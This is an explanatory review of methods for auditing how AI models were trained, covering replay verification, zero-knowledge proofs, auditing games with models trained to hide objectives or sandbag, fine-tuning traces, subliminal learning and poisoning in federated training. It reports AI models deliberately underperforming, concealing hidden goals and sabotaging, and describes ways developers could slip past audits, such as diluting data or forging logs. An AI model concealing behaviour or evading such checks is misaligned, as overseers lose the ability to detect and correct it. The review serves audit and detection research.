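After the program records a step's result, it hashes the record to get a number between 0 and 1, and replays the step if the number is at most 0.01. The developer cannot tell which 1% of steps will be replayed before committing to their results. The developer also cannot keep restarting the run to get a more favorable selection, because the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned one as a failure.

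The replays run on the developer's own processors, so the data never leave the company. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split between two processors, the procedure took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Replaying 1% of the steps detected nearly every insertion, deletion or substitution of data large enough to count as effective poisoning. The memorization test from Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data. However, the simulated cheating was spread evenly over the run, and a developer that made its changes in fewer steps would be harder to catch.

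The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Undeclared data usually change the optimizer state, which a replay compares in full, so each false step has a 1% chance of being caught. But if a change affects only the weights and does not show up in the sketch, the replay is guaranteed to catch it only if it checks one of the altered weights. For a change to 1,000 of two billion weights, the proven chance of detection is 0.01 × 1,000/2,000,000,000, or one in 200 million per step. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a model with 100 million parameters to evade the sketch, and the sketch detected every version they reported. This is reassuring, but they tested only one kind of attack on a much smaller model.

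What the record certifies depends on what else the auditor can see.

| What the auditor can see | What the record can certify |
|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Which data the run used, and that given test material was not among them |
| Weights only | That given test material was not among the training data |
| Only the model's answers | Nothing |

An auditor behind a privacy barrier will be in the second row at best. That still helps it check a company's promise not to train on the auditor's test questions. The record contains a fingerprint of every passage of a fixed length in the training data. The auditor fingerprints its questions the same way and looks for matches, which will find exact copies but not reworded questions.

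The same feature weakens privacy, because anyone who has the record and already has a text can test whether the developer trained on that text. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard uses this test to recognise well-known datasets. If a run included users' conversations, publishing the record could let someone confirm that a particular message was in the data, so the developer should probably show the record only to the auditor.

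The biggest weakness is that the recording program runs on the audited developer's machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to protect the secrets inside, and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. They call their protection of the surrounding Python software "best-effort". These assumptions are reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard, the intended use, but a large AI company has skilled security engineers and much more to gain from cheating. The design also allows a zero-knowledge proof to replace the scrambled code, though this takes more computation.

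### Replaying blocks inside a sealed processor

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) relies on trusted hardware instead. It covers the case of a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a proprietary model. The customer supplies the data but may not see the weights, which is the reverse of the auditor's usual problem.

Doing all the training inside a sealed processor is impractical. Training even a fairly small image model this way took 211 seconds instead of 7, and large language models don't fit in the processor's protected memory. A system called AFTUNE therefore trains on ordinary hardware and divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. It saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later chooses some blocks, and the sealed processor replays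 only those.

This added 11–28% to the training time of a model with 14 billion parameters, and 18–36% for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks reduce the overhead of recording but take longer to check. For the 14-billion-parameter model, checking each block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Storage is a bigger burden, as that model needed at least 179 gigabytes for 2,048 examples. At the same rate, 100,000 examples would need nearly nine terabytes.

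The table gives the researchers' calculated chances of catching different kinds of cheating in a run of 2,048 examples on the smaller model.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, only where data enter the model | 97.8% |
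| Alters 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

When checking for poisoned data, which blocks auditors replay matters more than how many. Only the blocks containing the model's first layers take in the training examples. Replaying any later block would show correct arithmetic on numbers the poison had already affected.

AFTUNE could also keep data hidden from an auditor, but the sealed processor would then have to compare each batch with the dataset the developer had committed to. The customer in the study can recognise substituted data without this check because it supplied the originals.

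### How much difference should the checker accept?

The tolerance must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to leave dishonest ones little room to cheat. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (June 2026) set it by measuring honest runs. They replayed the same training on ten types of processor and recorded how much the gradients differed. (A gradient is a list of numbers that indicates which way, and how strongly, to adjust each weight.) They kept a profile of the differences, including the median and the 90th percentile, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights. They then tripled these levels to set the limits for audits.

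Fewer than 0.5% of honest steps exceeded the limits even before the researchers tripled them. When the researchers applied tripled limits from one dataset to another, they wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments, so a developer that changes its data substantially may need new measurements.

Su and colleagues then attacked their own check. They chose 100 cases in which a four-billion-parameter model narrowly preferred the right answer, and pushed it towards a wrong one as hard as each check would allow. With no check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 answers, and the memorization test from Choi and colleagues did not reduce that number. With the OVIG limits, it changed none. A check on the distance between weights, as in the formula above, also stopped every attack when each replay covered a single step. When each replay covered 2,000 steps, that check stopped none of the attacks, while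 OVIG still stopped them all. The researchers used simplified versions of the rival checks, so the results are better evidence about the choice of tolerance than about the complete rival systems.

Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably have missed this manipulation. In a related experiment on an image classifier, the attack succeeded on all ten targets while overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

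Longer segments make the scheme more practical because the developer stores fewer checkpoints. In a projected run of a million steps that trained 24.9 million of the model's four billion parameters, saving evidence every 2,000 steps cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. With 5% of the segments replayed, the audit added 14.3% to the computation required.

A provider that cheated in only one of the 500 segments would still have a 95% chance of escaping detection. OVIG therefore requires a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails the audit. For this run, the calculated deposit is about $490 if the audit covers 5% of segments and about $2,400 if it covers 1%. An AI company under a voluntary audit has no deposit at stake unless it agrees to one.

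OVIG does not protect the data, because the committee that carries out the replays sees the data it needs. Most of the committee must also be honest. An auditor could still use OVIG's method to set the tolerance for replays inside a sealed processor.

### What does a zero-knowledge proof of training cost?

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it gave a certain answer. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training takes far longer and often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. It takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million parameters, according to Liu and Sharma, but a model with 100 billion parameters is 10,000 times as large.

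Later work has therefore concentrated on fine-tuning with adapters. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *VeriLoRA* (2025) used this approach to prove that models with billions of parameters were fine-tuned correctly, without revealing the weights or the data.

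*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) gives more detail on how long the proofs take. On a server with several high-end graphics processors, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with adapters of rank 8, and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours at rank 8, although several machines could share the work. The system combines the proofs into a single file of about four megabytes, which a laptop can check in less than 0.2 seconds. The developer does nearly all of the computation, so many auditors could check the same run with little effort.

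The method also changes the training slightly. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so the developer has to replace some of the model's usual functions with approximations. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2–3%. A developer might accept that for a small safety adapter, but probably not for its main model.

Akgül and colleagues can also prove that training complied with quotas, such as a 5% cap on medical examples, without revealing which examples the model saw. When they built a program to guess from the proofs whether a given example was in a batch, it did no better than chance. But the system counts examples by their tags, so a medical record tagged as general text would count towards the wrong quota.

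Auditors can answer some questions without a proof of every training step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of a single property of training. In one, the developer proves that a committed checkpoint achieves a claimed result on inputs chosen by the auditor. The work this proof requires does not depend on the length of the training. It would let an auditor confirm the test results of a secret early checkpoint, but not which data produced the checkpoint.

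### Asking questions about data that stay hidden

An auditor usually wants to learn something about the data as well as confirm that they match a fingerprint. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, which works in two stages. The developer first commits to the dataset and the final weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. The auditor then sends a test, which can be any agreed calculation on the data and weights. The developer runs it and returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

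Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of 100,000 fine-tuning examples teach the model to refuse a request. The auditor writes a program that counts refusals, and the developer runs it and returns 8,214 with a proof. The auditor learns the count without reading any of the examples. Without the first stage, the developer could run the program on a cleaner dataset that it had never used for training.

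The accuracy of the count depends on the program. One that looks for "I can't help" will miss politely worded refusals. A language model would recognise more of them, but the proof would take much more computation. Running the same test in trusted hardware should take far less. The auditor can estimate the program's error rate on similar public examples, though the hidden ones may differ.

The answers can reveal private information, as small counts can in medical networks. For instance, an auditor could ask for the same count with and without one record. Both sides should therefore agree on the tests in advance and limit their number. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret.

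Other questions, such as whether a response is flattering, need human judgment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can cover every calculation that relies on outside answers like these. They also found that the problem can be avoided if whoever gives the answers signs each one cryptographically.

Annotators could sign their preferences when they record them. The developer could later prove how often annotators chose the more flattering answer, without revealing the conversations or being able to alter the choices. The signatures would not show that the annotators had read the answers carefully.

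### What a successful replay leaves open

If every check succeeds, the auditor has good evidence that the declared data and procedure produced the model, but still does not know whether the data were harmless or whether the developer described them truthfully. A file named "honesty examples" could consist entirely of flattery, and every replay of training on it would match. The ZkAudit paper lists poisoned data among the method's limitations for the same reason.

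The evidence also covers only the recorded part of the model's history. Liu and Sharma assume that the auditor has the starting weights and can inspect them. If a developer begins the recorded run from a model that already has a hidden behaviour, the replays will not reveal where it came from. The record therefore has to start from random weights, or from an earlier model with its own verified record. The auditor also has to confirm that customers are using the model that passed. AFTUNE can do this by replaying parts of the calculation behind individual answers.

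Reinforcement learning adds another gap, because each batch contains the model's attempts and the grader's scores. A checker who replays the update can confirm that the model learned from the recorded scores, but not that the declared grader produced them. The developer would also have to commit to the grader and let the checker rerun some of the scoring. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a verifiable reward-model service, which could help where the grader is a reward model.

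Even that would not have caught the misplaced penalty in Google's run if the developer had committed to the faulty code, because a checker would have applied the same penalty to the same text and got the same weights. To find the error, the auditor would have needed to test the committed code directly, for example by changing only the model's written reasoning and seeing whether the score changed.

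## What does the finished model reveal about its training data?

A finished model's weights are evidence about its training that doesn't depend on the developer's records, just as the blood samples in TOPCAT didn't depend on the clinics' forms. An auditor can question the model, study its internal calculations or compare it with an earlier checkpoint without opening a training file. To measure how much these methods reveal, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

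### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these auditing games, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the organisers trained a language model on these false beliefs and then trained it to hide them. Its hidden objective was to score well by exploiting the biases.

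*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Goyal and colleagues compare the fourth team, which had only the public interface, with a successful team that had both the weights and the training data, so their comparison can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same puzzle to an automated agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal calculations into concepts people can read. A single agent solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key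 to solving the puzzle. It had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Other researchers later built an open copy of the game's model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that got this copy to report its own misbehaviour. The adapter stays off while the model answers a question, then switches on to review the answer. None of its training examples involved the 52 biases that the model had learned from its own training data. With the adapter, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without it, the model never reported exploiting one.

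An ordinary copy of the underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 46.1% of the same bad answers just by reading them, so some of the misbehaviour was visible in the answers themselves. The adapter's written reviews went further and in many cases named the invented bias behind an answer. These are the best results from several wordings of the review instruction, though. The instruction also specified what kind of misbehaviour to look for, so an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has a harder task.

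### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Testing a method on one hidden objective gives little evidence of how well it works, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained each into four models. Two learned from example conversations and two from invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour.

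An automated investigator examined each model without seeing its training data and submitted ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by giving the model the beginnings of many texts, without the usual chat format, and collecting the continuations. The tool worked especially well on models trained on documents, which tended to continue in the style of those documents, and reached 86.6% on the easiest group.

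The tools averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's internal calculations did worse, on average, than chat alone.

These rates determine how much a clean audit should lower an auditor's suspicion. If an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such a fault, and the audit would find it 86.6% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. If the audit would find it only 22.2% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 16%. Both figures assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. An auditor who can't see how the developer trained the model may not know which rate applies.

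False alarms can also be a serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging.

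In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The game had few models and only one team of auditors, so its error rates aren't reliable. But it does represent the case an outside auditor should worry about most, where the developer is actively trying to mislead them.

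Anthropic had more success with models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher working with an automated auditor had two hours to judge five models, and correctly identified three saboteurs and two harmless models. On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 of them. Summaries had the same weakness in the medical trials whose spreadsheets Carlisle examined. An auditor should therefore read the most suspicious conversations as well as the overall scores.

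### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

If the developer also supplies a checkpoint from before fine-tuning, the auditor can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this with 33 test models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They fed 10,000 unrelated texts to the models before and after fine-tuning and recorded their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They then averaged the differences over the first five tokens of each text.

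The average difference often indicated the subject of the training data. When the researchers translated it into words, the results for a model trained on false facts about baking included "culinary". When they enlarged the difference and added it back into the model's activations, the model's answers to ordinary requests began to resemble the training data.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an automated investigator, which could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator that had 50 prompts but no clues. The investigator gave a good detailed description for 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without them.

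The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning slightly towards baking, even on text about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the change from the fine-tuned models. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, as expected, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

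Mixing in other data hides the traces. When the researchers mixed 40,000 fine-tuning documents with the same number of ordinary ones, the investigator's average score never exceeded two out of five. Adding only 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the traces considerably. The broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Since developers normally fine-tune on varied data, the 91% is probably much too optimistic for a commercial model. A developer could also dilute a narrow dataset to hide it, although this made the false facts harder to teach in one of the three models.

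Diluted data can still leave a trace that a more sensitive method detects. Kocher and colleagues compare logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token *v* after a text *x*, they calculate

Δ_v(*x*) = ℓ_after,v(*x*) − ℓ_before,v(*x*),

where ℓ is the logit. If fine-tuning raises the logit for "chocolate" by three points and leaves the others alone, the word becomes about 20 times as likely. A word that started at one in a million would still almost never appear in the model's answers, so an auditor who only read those answers would miss the change.

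With the recommended settings, the method checks 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then keeps the 100 tokens that appear on the most lists. It outperformed the method of Minder and colleagues at every level of dilution, including when ordinary text outnumbered the fine-tuning data two to one.

On the open copy of the auditing-game model, the top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. They included "chocolate" and also "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another bias. Such matches are easier to recognise with a list of the biases, which the researchers already had. A real auditor would not have that list, so they would know from "chocolate" which topic to ask about, but not what was wrong.

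The developer could run this comparison on its own machines and give the auditor only the 100 tokens. The auditor would still need to know that the earlier checkpoint was genuine and that the developer had run the agreed program. The methods in the previous section could help establish this.

Another approach uses further training to test a particular suspicion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of its trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it openly with less change. If *e*(*p*) is the score for the behaviour after training a share *p* of those numbers, the measure is

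*R* = *e*(*p*)/*e*(1).

The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, and *R* for that behaviour was 0.64 when *p* was 5%. *R* was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to provoke. The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from their original version, though Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but not the situation that triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this method with others in a realistic audit.

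It is generally hard to say which comparison works best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers score one leading method on individual prompts and another on whole models, so the two methods' results aren't comparable.

A trace may also reveal the subject of the training but not whether it did harm. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its test for reward hacking. The suspect model had done nearly all its reinforcement learning on tasks related to grading, so the detector might have responded to that training in general rather than to a hidden tendency to cheat. An auditor would have to look at the rewards to tell the two apart.

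### Was this text in the training set?

Auditors sometimes want to know whether a model was trained on a particular text, such as a test question that the developer promised to exclude. If they have no trustworthy training record in which to look up the text's fingerprint, they can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. The simplest version, like the memorization test from Choi and colleagues, checks how well the model predicts the text. But a model also predicts clichés and famous quotations well, so a good prediction alone is weak evidence that the text was in the training set.

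The usefulness of such a test depends mainly on how often it flags texts that were not in the training set. For example, an auditor might check 10,000 questions, 100 of which the developer had secretly trained on. The table shows what to expect from a test that catches 30% of the questions used in training.

| False alarm rate | Training questions flagged | Other questions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
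|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 495 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 75% |

At the higher false alarm rate, the auditor could not even be confident that the developer had used any of the questions. Chance alone would produce about 500 flags, give or take 20 or so, and the test produced 525. At the lower rate, chance would produce about 10, so 40 flags would be strong evidence that the developer broke its promise, assuming that errors on different questions are independent.

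To measure the false alarm rate, the auditor needs texts that were definitely not in the training set but otherwise resemble those that were. Such texts are hard to find. Anything published after training finished is outside the set, but it also mentions newer events and uses newer words. A test could separate the two groups by date and appear to detect training data.

In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) address this problem, aiming to measure how much a model leaks about its training data in terms of differential privacy. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a small ε means strong privacy. If a coin toss determines whether each record goes into the training set, no test can identify membership correctly more than e^ε/(1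 + e^ε) of the time on average. A test that is right 90% of the time would therefore show that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

Previous audits randomised the training data in this way, which requires control of the training and sometimes many repeated runs. Zero-Run auditing needs only the finished model, some texts known to be in the training set and some known to be outside it. But without randomisation, the calculation can be badly wrong. Cebere and colleagues imagine an algorithm that ignores its data, so that ε is zero. If the texts inside the set are books from before 2020 and those outside are from after 2023, a test could still guess which set a book came from with 90% accuracy by recognising newer books. An auditor who overlooked the difference in dates would report an ε of 2.2.

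Their correction starts by estimating the propensity score, which is the probability that a text belongs to the training group judging only from the text itself:

π(*x*) = P(member | *x*).

The audit then attributes to the model only what the test can guess beyond this. In experiments with images and with GPT-2-small, a small language model, ignoring the difference between the groups could give false results. The corrected estimates remained valid, and they were informative when the two groups overlapped enough. If the groups have nothing in common, no correction can separate the model's leakage from the difference in dates.

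Zero-Run measures leakage in general, not whether a disputed text was in the training set. For that question, its main value to an auditor is its warning about unmatched comparisons. Protecting users' privacy also conflicts with this kind of auditing. If a developer trains with a very small ε, nobody can reliably tell from the model whether a single record was included.

An owner may be able to dispute even a correct finding that a record was used in training. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how an owner could produce a training log that leaves out a record it used. The owner replaces each batch containing the record with a batch of other examples that changes the weights in almost the same way. Anyone who replays the forged log gets nearly the same model. This worked for at least 98.8% of the images in one standard dataset and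 87.8% in another.

The objection is weaker against a well-planned audit. The models were small image classifiers, and the forgery depends on the checker accepting small differences between replays. It also works only if the owner can write the log after the accusation, which committing to the batches during training would prevent. Kong and colleagues also found that the forgery fails for unusual records, because no other examples have the same effect. A developer should therefore find it difficult to explain away canary texts, which auditors deliberately make unusual.

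### When reading the data isn't enough

Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. Afterwards, the student names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions. People and language models that read the numbers find at most a faint trace of the preference.

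Traits pass from teacher to student most consistently when both come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), although they can pass between different models if the training questions cover a wide enough range. This suggests that the signal lies in the details of the weights rather than in the meaning of the numbers. As further evidence, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one family of models and 1.3 in another. If the transfer depended on some hidden meaning in the numbers, noise would be unlikely to strengthen it.

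A developer can also give a model a trait by filtering existing preference data, without a teacher model writing any of it. A model that already has the trait scores the examples, and the developer keeps those that best agree with it. Every example kept could be a real annotator's honest choice. An auditor who read them all might find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from which examples the developer kept.

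Examining a model can reveal traits that reading its training data does not. One of the 33 models in the study by Minder and colleagues had trained only on number sequences from a teacher model that loved cats. The investigator identified the love of cats from the activation differences, without prompting the model. This is only one model, and a love of cats is much easier to recognise than a slight tendency to conceal mistakes.

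Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave broadly, an effect that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. Minder and colleagues studied it in models that became generally misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Someone reviewing the financial data would see that the advice was reckless, but would have no reason from the text alone to expect misbehaviour on other subjects. With the activation differences, but before sending any prompts, the investigator reliably detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six models.

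An auditor therefore doesn't always need to see the data, and seeing it isn't always enough, so the auditor should use the model and the data to check each other. If comparing checkpoints turns up chemistry terms and the developer's data list includes no chemistry, the list may be incomplete. If a reviewer finds a file of reckless investment advice, the auditor should test the model on medicine, honesty and obedience to oversight as well as on money.

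Because of subliminal learning, the developer should also record which model wrote or selected the examples in each dataset and what instructions it had. An auditor could then examine that model too. In the owl experiment, the auditor would see the instruction to love owls, even though the numbers looked harmless.

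## How can training shared among several institutions or suppliers be monitored?

When several hospitals, computer owners or data suppliers contribute to one model, the coordinator may be able to compare them, much as one can compare the sites of a clinical trial. How well this works depends on what the coordinator sees and how much honest contributors differ from one another.

| Arrangement | Monitored unit | Typical number | What the coordinator sees |
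|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Participating institution or device | 10 to 100 in the language-model studies below, sometimes hundreds of thousands | Each participant's update to the weights, or only the total |
| Reinforcement learning on outsiders' computers | Contributor's computer | 18 named contributors in the run below | Every task, answer and score |
| Purchased human data | Annotator or supplier company | About 230 annotators in one dataset, but often only a few companies | Every answer, and often how long it took |

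### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, the coordinator starts each round by sending the current weights, *w*_t, to some of the participants. Participant *i* trains the model on its own *n*_i examples, ends up with weights *w*_i, and returns only the update, Δ_i = *w*_i − *w*_t. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the old weights:

*w*_{t+1} = *w*_t + η Σ *n*_iΔ_i / Σ *n*_i,

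where η sets the size of the step. If three hospitals with equal amounts of data change one weight by 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the average change is 0.1. With η at 1, a weight of 1.0 becomes 1.1.

The hospitals don't share their records, but the updates they send can still reveal them. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that researchers have reconstructed private training examples from individual updates. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator learn only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If the first two hospitals have updates of 0.2 and 0.4 and agree on 7, they send 7.2 and −6.6. Neither number reveals the update behind it, but the two still add up to 0.6.

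Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates that a central monitor would compare. If one hospital sent an update of 30, the coordinator might notice a strange total but could not tell which hospital had caused it. A trial sponsor that received only the average blood pressure of all its patients would have the same problem.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A dishonest participant can gain influence by multiplying its update. In experiments by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues with small image classifiers, a single participant multiplied its update by 30 in one task and 100 in another. One round was enough to make the joint model classify images of a 7 as a 1, or green cars as birds.

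The remedy is a limit on the size, or norm, of each update:

‖Δ_i‖ = √(Σ_j Δ_ij²) ≤ *B*.

An update's norm measures its size. For example, an update that changes two weights by 0.3 and 0.4 has a norm of 0.5. Each participant commits to its hidden update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the norm is no more than a limit, *B*. The coordinator can then reject an oversized update without seeing its contents. In the experiments, a limit stopped the one-round attack, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. A suitable limit also stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy on the main task.

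The limit worked less well when the attacker targeted rare cases, such as European-style 7s or one airline's planes. Few honest participants have such examples, so their updates do little to correct what the attacker teaches. This exception is worrying for alignment because a hidden behaviour that appears only after an unusual phrase is also a rare case.

Newer systems make these proofs more practical. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) adds up the updates in three rounds of messages, however many participants there are. The best earlier system with similar guarantees needed 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 participants. In Armadillo, dishonest participants can affect the total only by misreporting their updates within the permitted range. Its privacy guarantee assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol, and the tested settings allow for at most 5% of participants being dishonest.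 *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has participants commit to every number in a rescaled update and to the update's norm before rescaling. It also suggests that they sign these commitments, which could later help an auditor establish who sent what.

Updates can be compared without anyone seeing them. *SLVR* (2025) describes a joint calculation on encrypted updates that limits their size to a multiple of the median norm and measures how each one affects the model's accuracy on other participants' private test data. These checks restore part of what a central monitor does, although an honest hospital with unusual patients might fail the accuracy test.

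### Unsafe participants with ordinary updates

A participant can make a language model less safe without sending an oversized update. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) simulated ten participants who jointly fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model. Seven trained on ordinary conversations, and three on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The researchers then tried six established defences, most of which look for updates that differ from the rest.

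Two years later, *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such defences in a similar experiment on the newer Llama 3.1. The table gives the share of the model's answers to harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe, for one combination of datasets that both studies used.

| Condition | Ye and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe participants | 66% | 76% |
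| Three of ten unsafe, no defence | 26% | 15% |
| Best of the older defences | 28% | 21% |
| The researchers' own method | 84% | 77% |

The older defences hardly helped. Ye and colleagues think this is because honest participants teach the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and unsafe participants teach it to answer harmful requests the same way, so their updates look alike. When the researchers gave participants five different kinds of data, the updates formed no clear clusters by similarity, and one defence excluded two honest participants.

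The experiment's design also made outliers hard to find. Thirty percent of participants were unsafe, above the roughly 20% at which bad sites start to look normal in central statistical monitoring. Each round used only three of the ten participants, chosen at random. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of the three would have been unsafe, so any outlier would have been an honest participant.

Ye and colleagues' own method repairs the model after the joint training. The coordinator fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of helpful answers and safe refusals, which another language model can write. This made the model safer than one trained without any unsafe participants, and its helpfulness score hardly changed. However, the method is not a form of monitoring, because it does not identify who caused the problem. It also probably fixes only faults that the coordinator thought to include in the examples.

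Tao and colleagues found a way to recognise unsafe updates. The participants trained only adapters, not the model's full weights. Before the joint training began, the researchers simulated honest and unsafe participants and trained a simple classifier to tell their adapter updates apart. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in part of the update and converts it into a probability that the participant is unsafe. The coordinator then gives suspicious participants less weight when averaging the updates.

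Shared training can be monitored with a classifier that compares each participant's update with known examples. Because it does not compare the update with other participants' updates, it does not require an honest majority. It worked even when half of the participants were unsafe, with 75% of answers still judged safe, and added about 3% to the training time.

But the researchers trained the classifier on the same kinds of unsafe data that it later had to detect, so it may miss new kinds of fault. It also needs retraining for each base model, and every participant has to start its adapter from the same random numbers. The classifier becomes less accurate as the joint model changes. The best version avoids this loss of accuracy by having each participant train a second adapter solely for checking. Since participants train that adapter themselves, one determined to cheat could presumably train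 it on clean data.

The coordinator also has to see each participant's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. For now, a federation therefore has to choose between the strongest privacy and the best published method of detecting unsafe participants. The classifier is simple enough that participants might be able to prove its result without revealing the update, and this would be worth testing.

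### Reinforcement learning on other people's computers

In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and separate computers can do this part. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters trained this way. Almost anyone with suitable hardware could contribute attempts at mathematics and programming problems. A trusted cluster used these attempts to update the weights. The contributors' computers did about 4.5 times as much calculation as the cluster.

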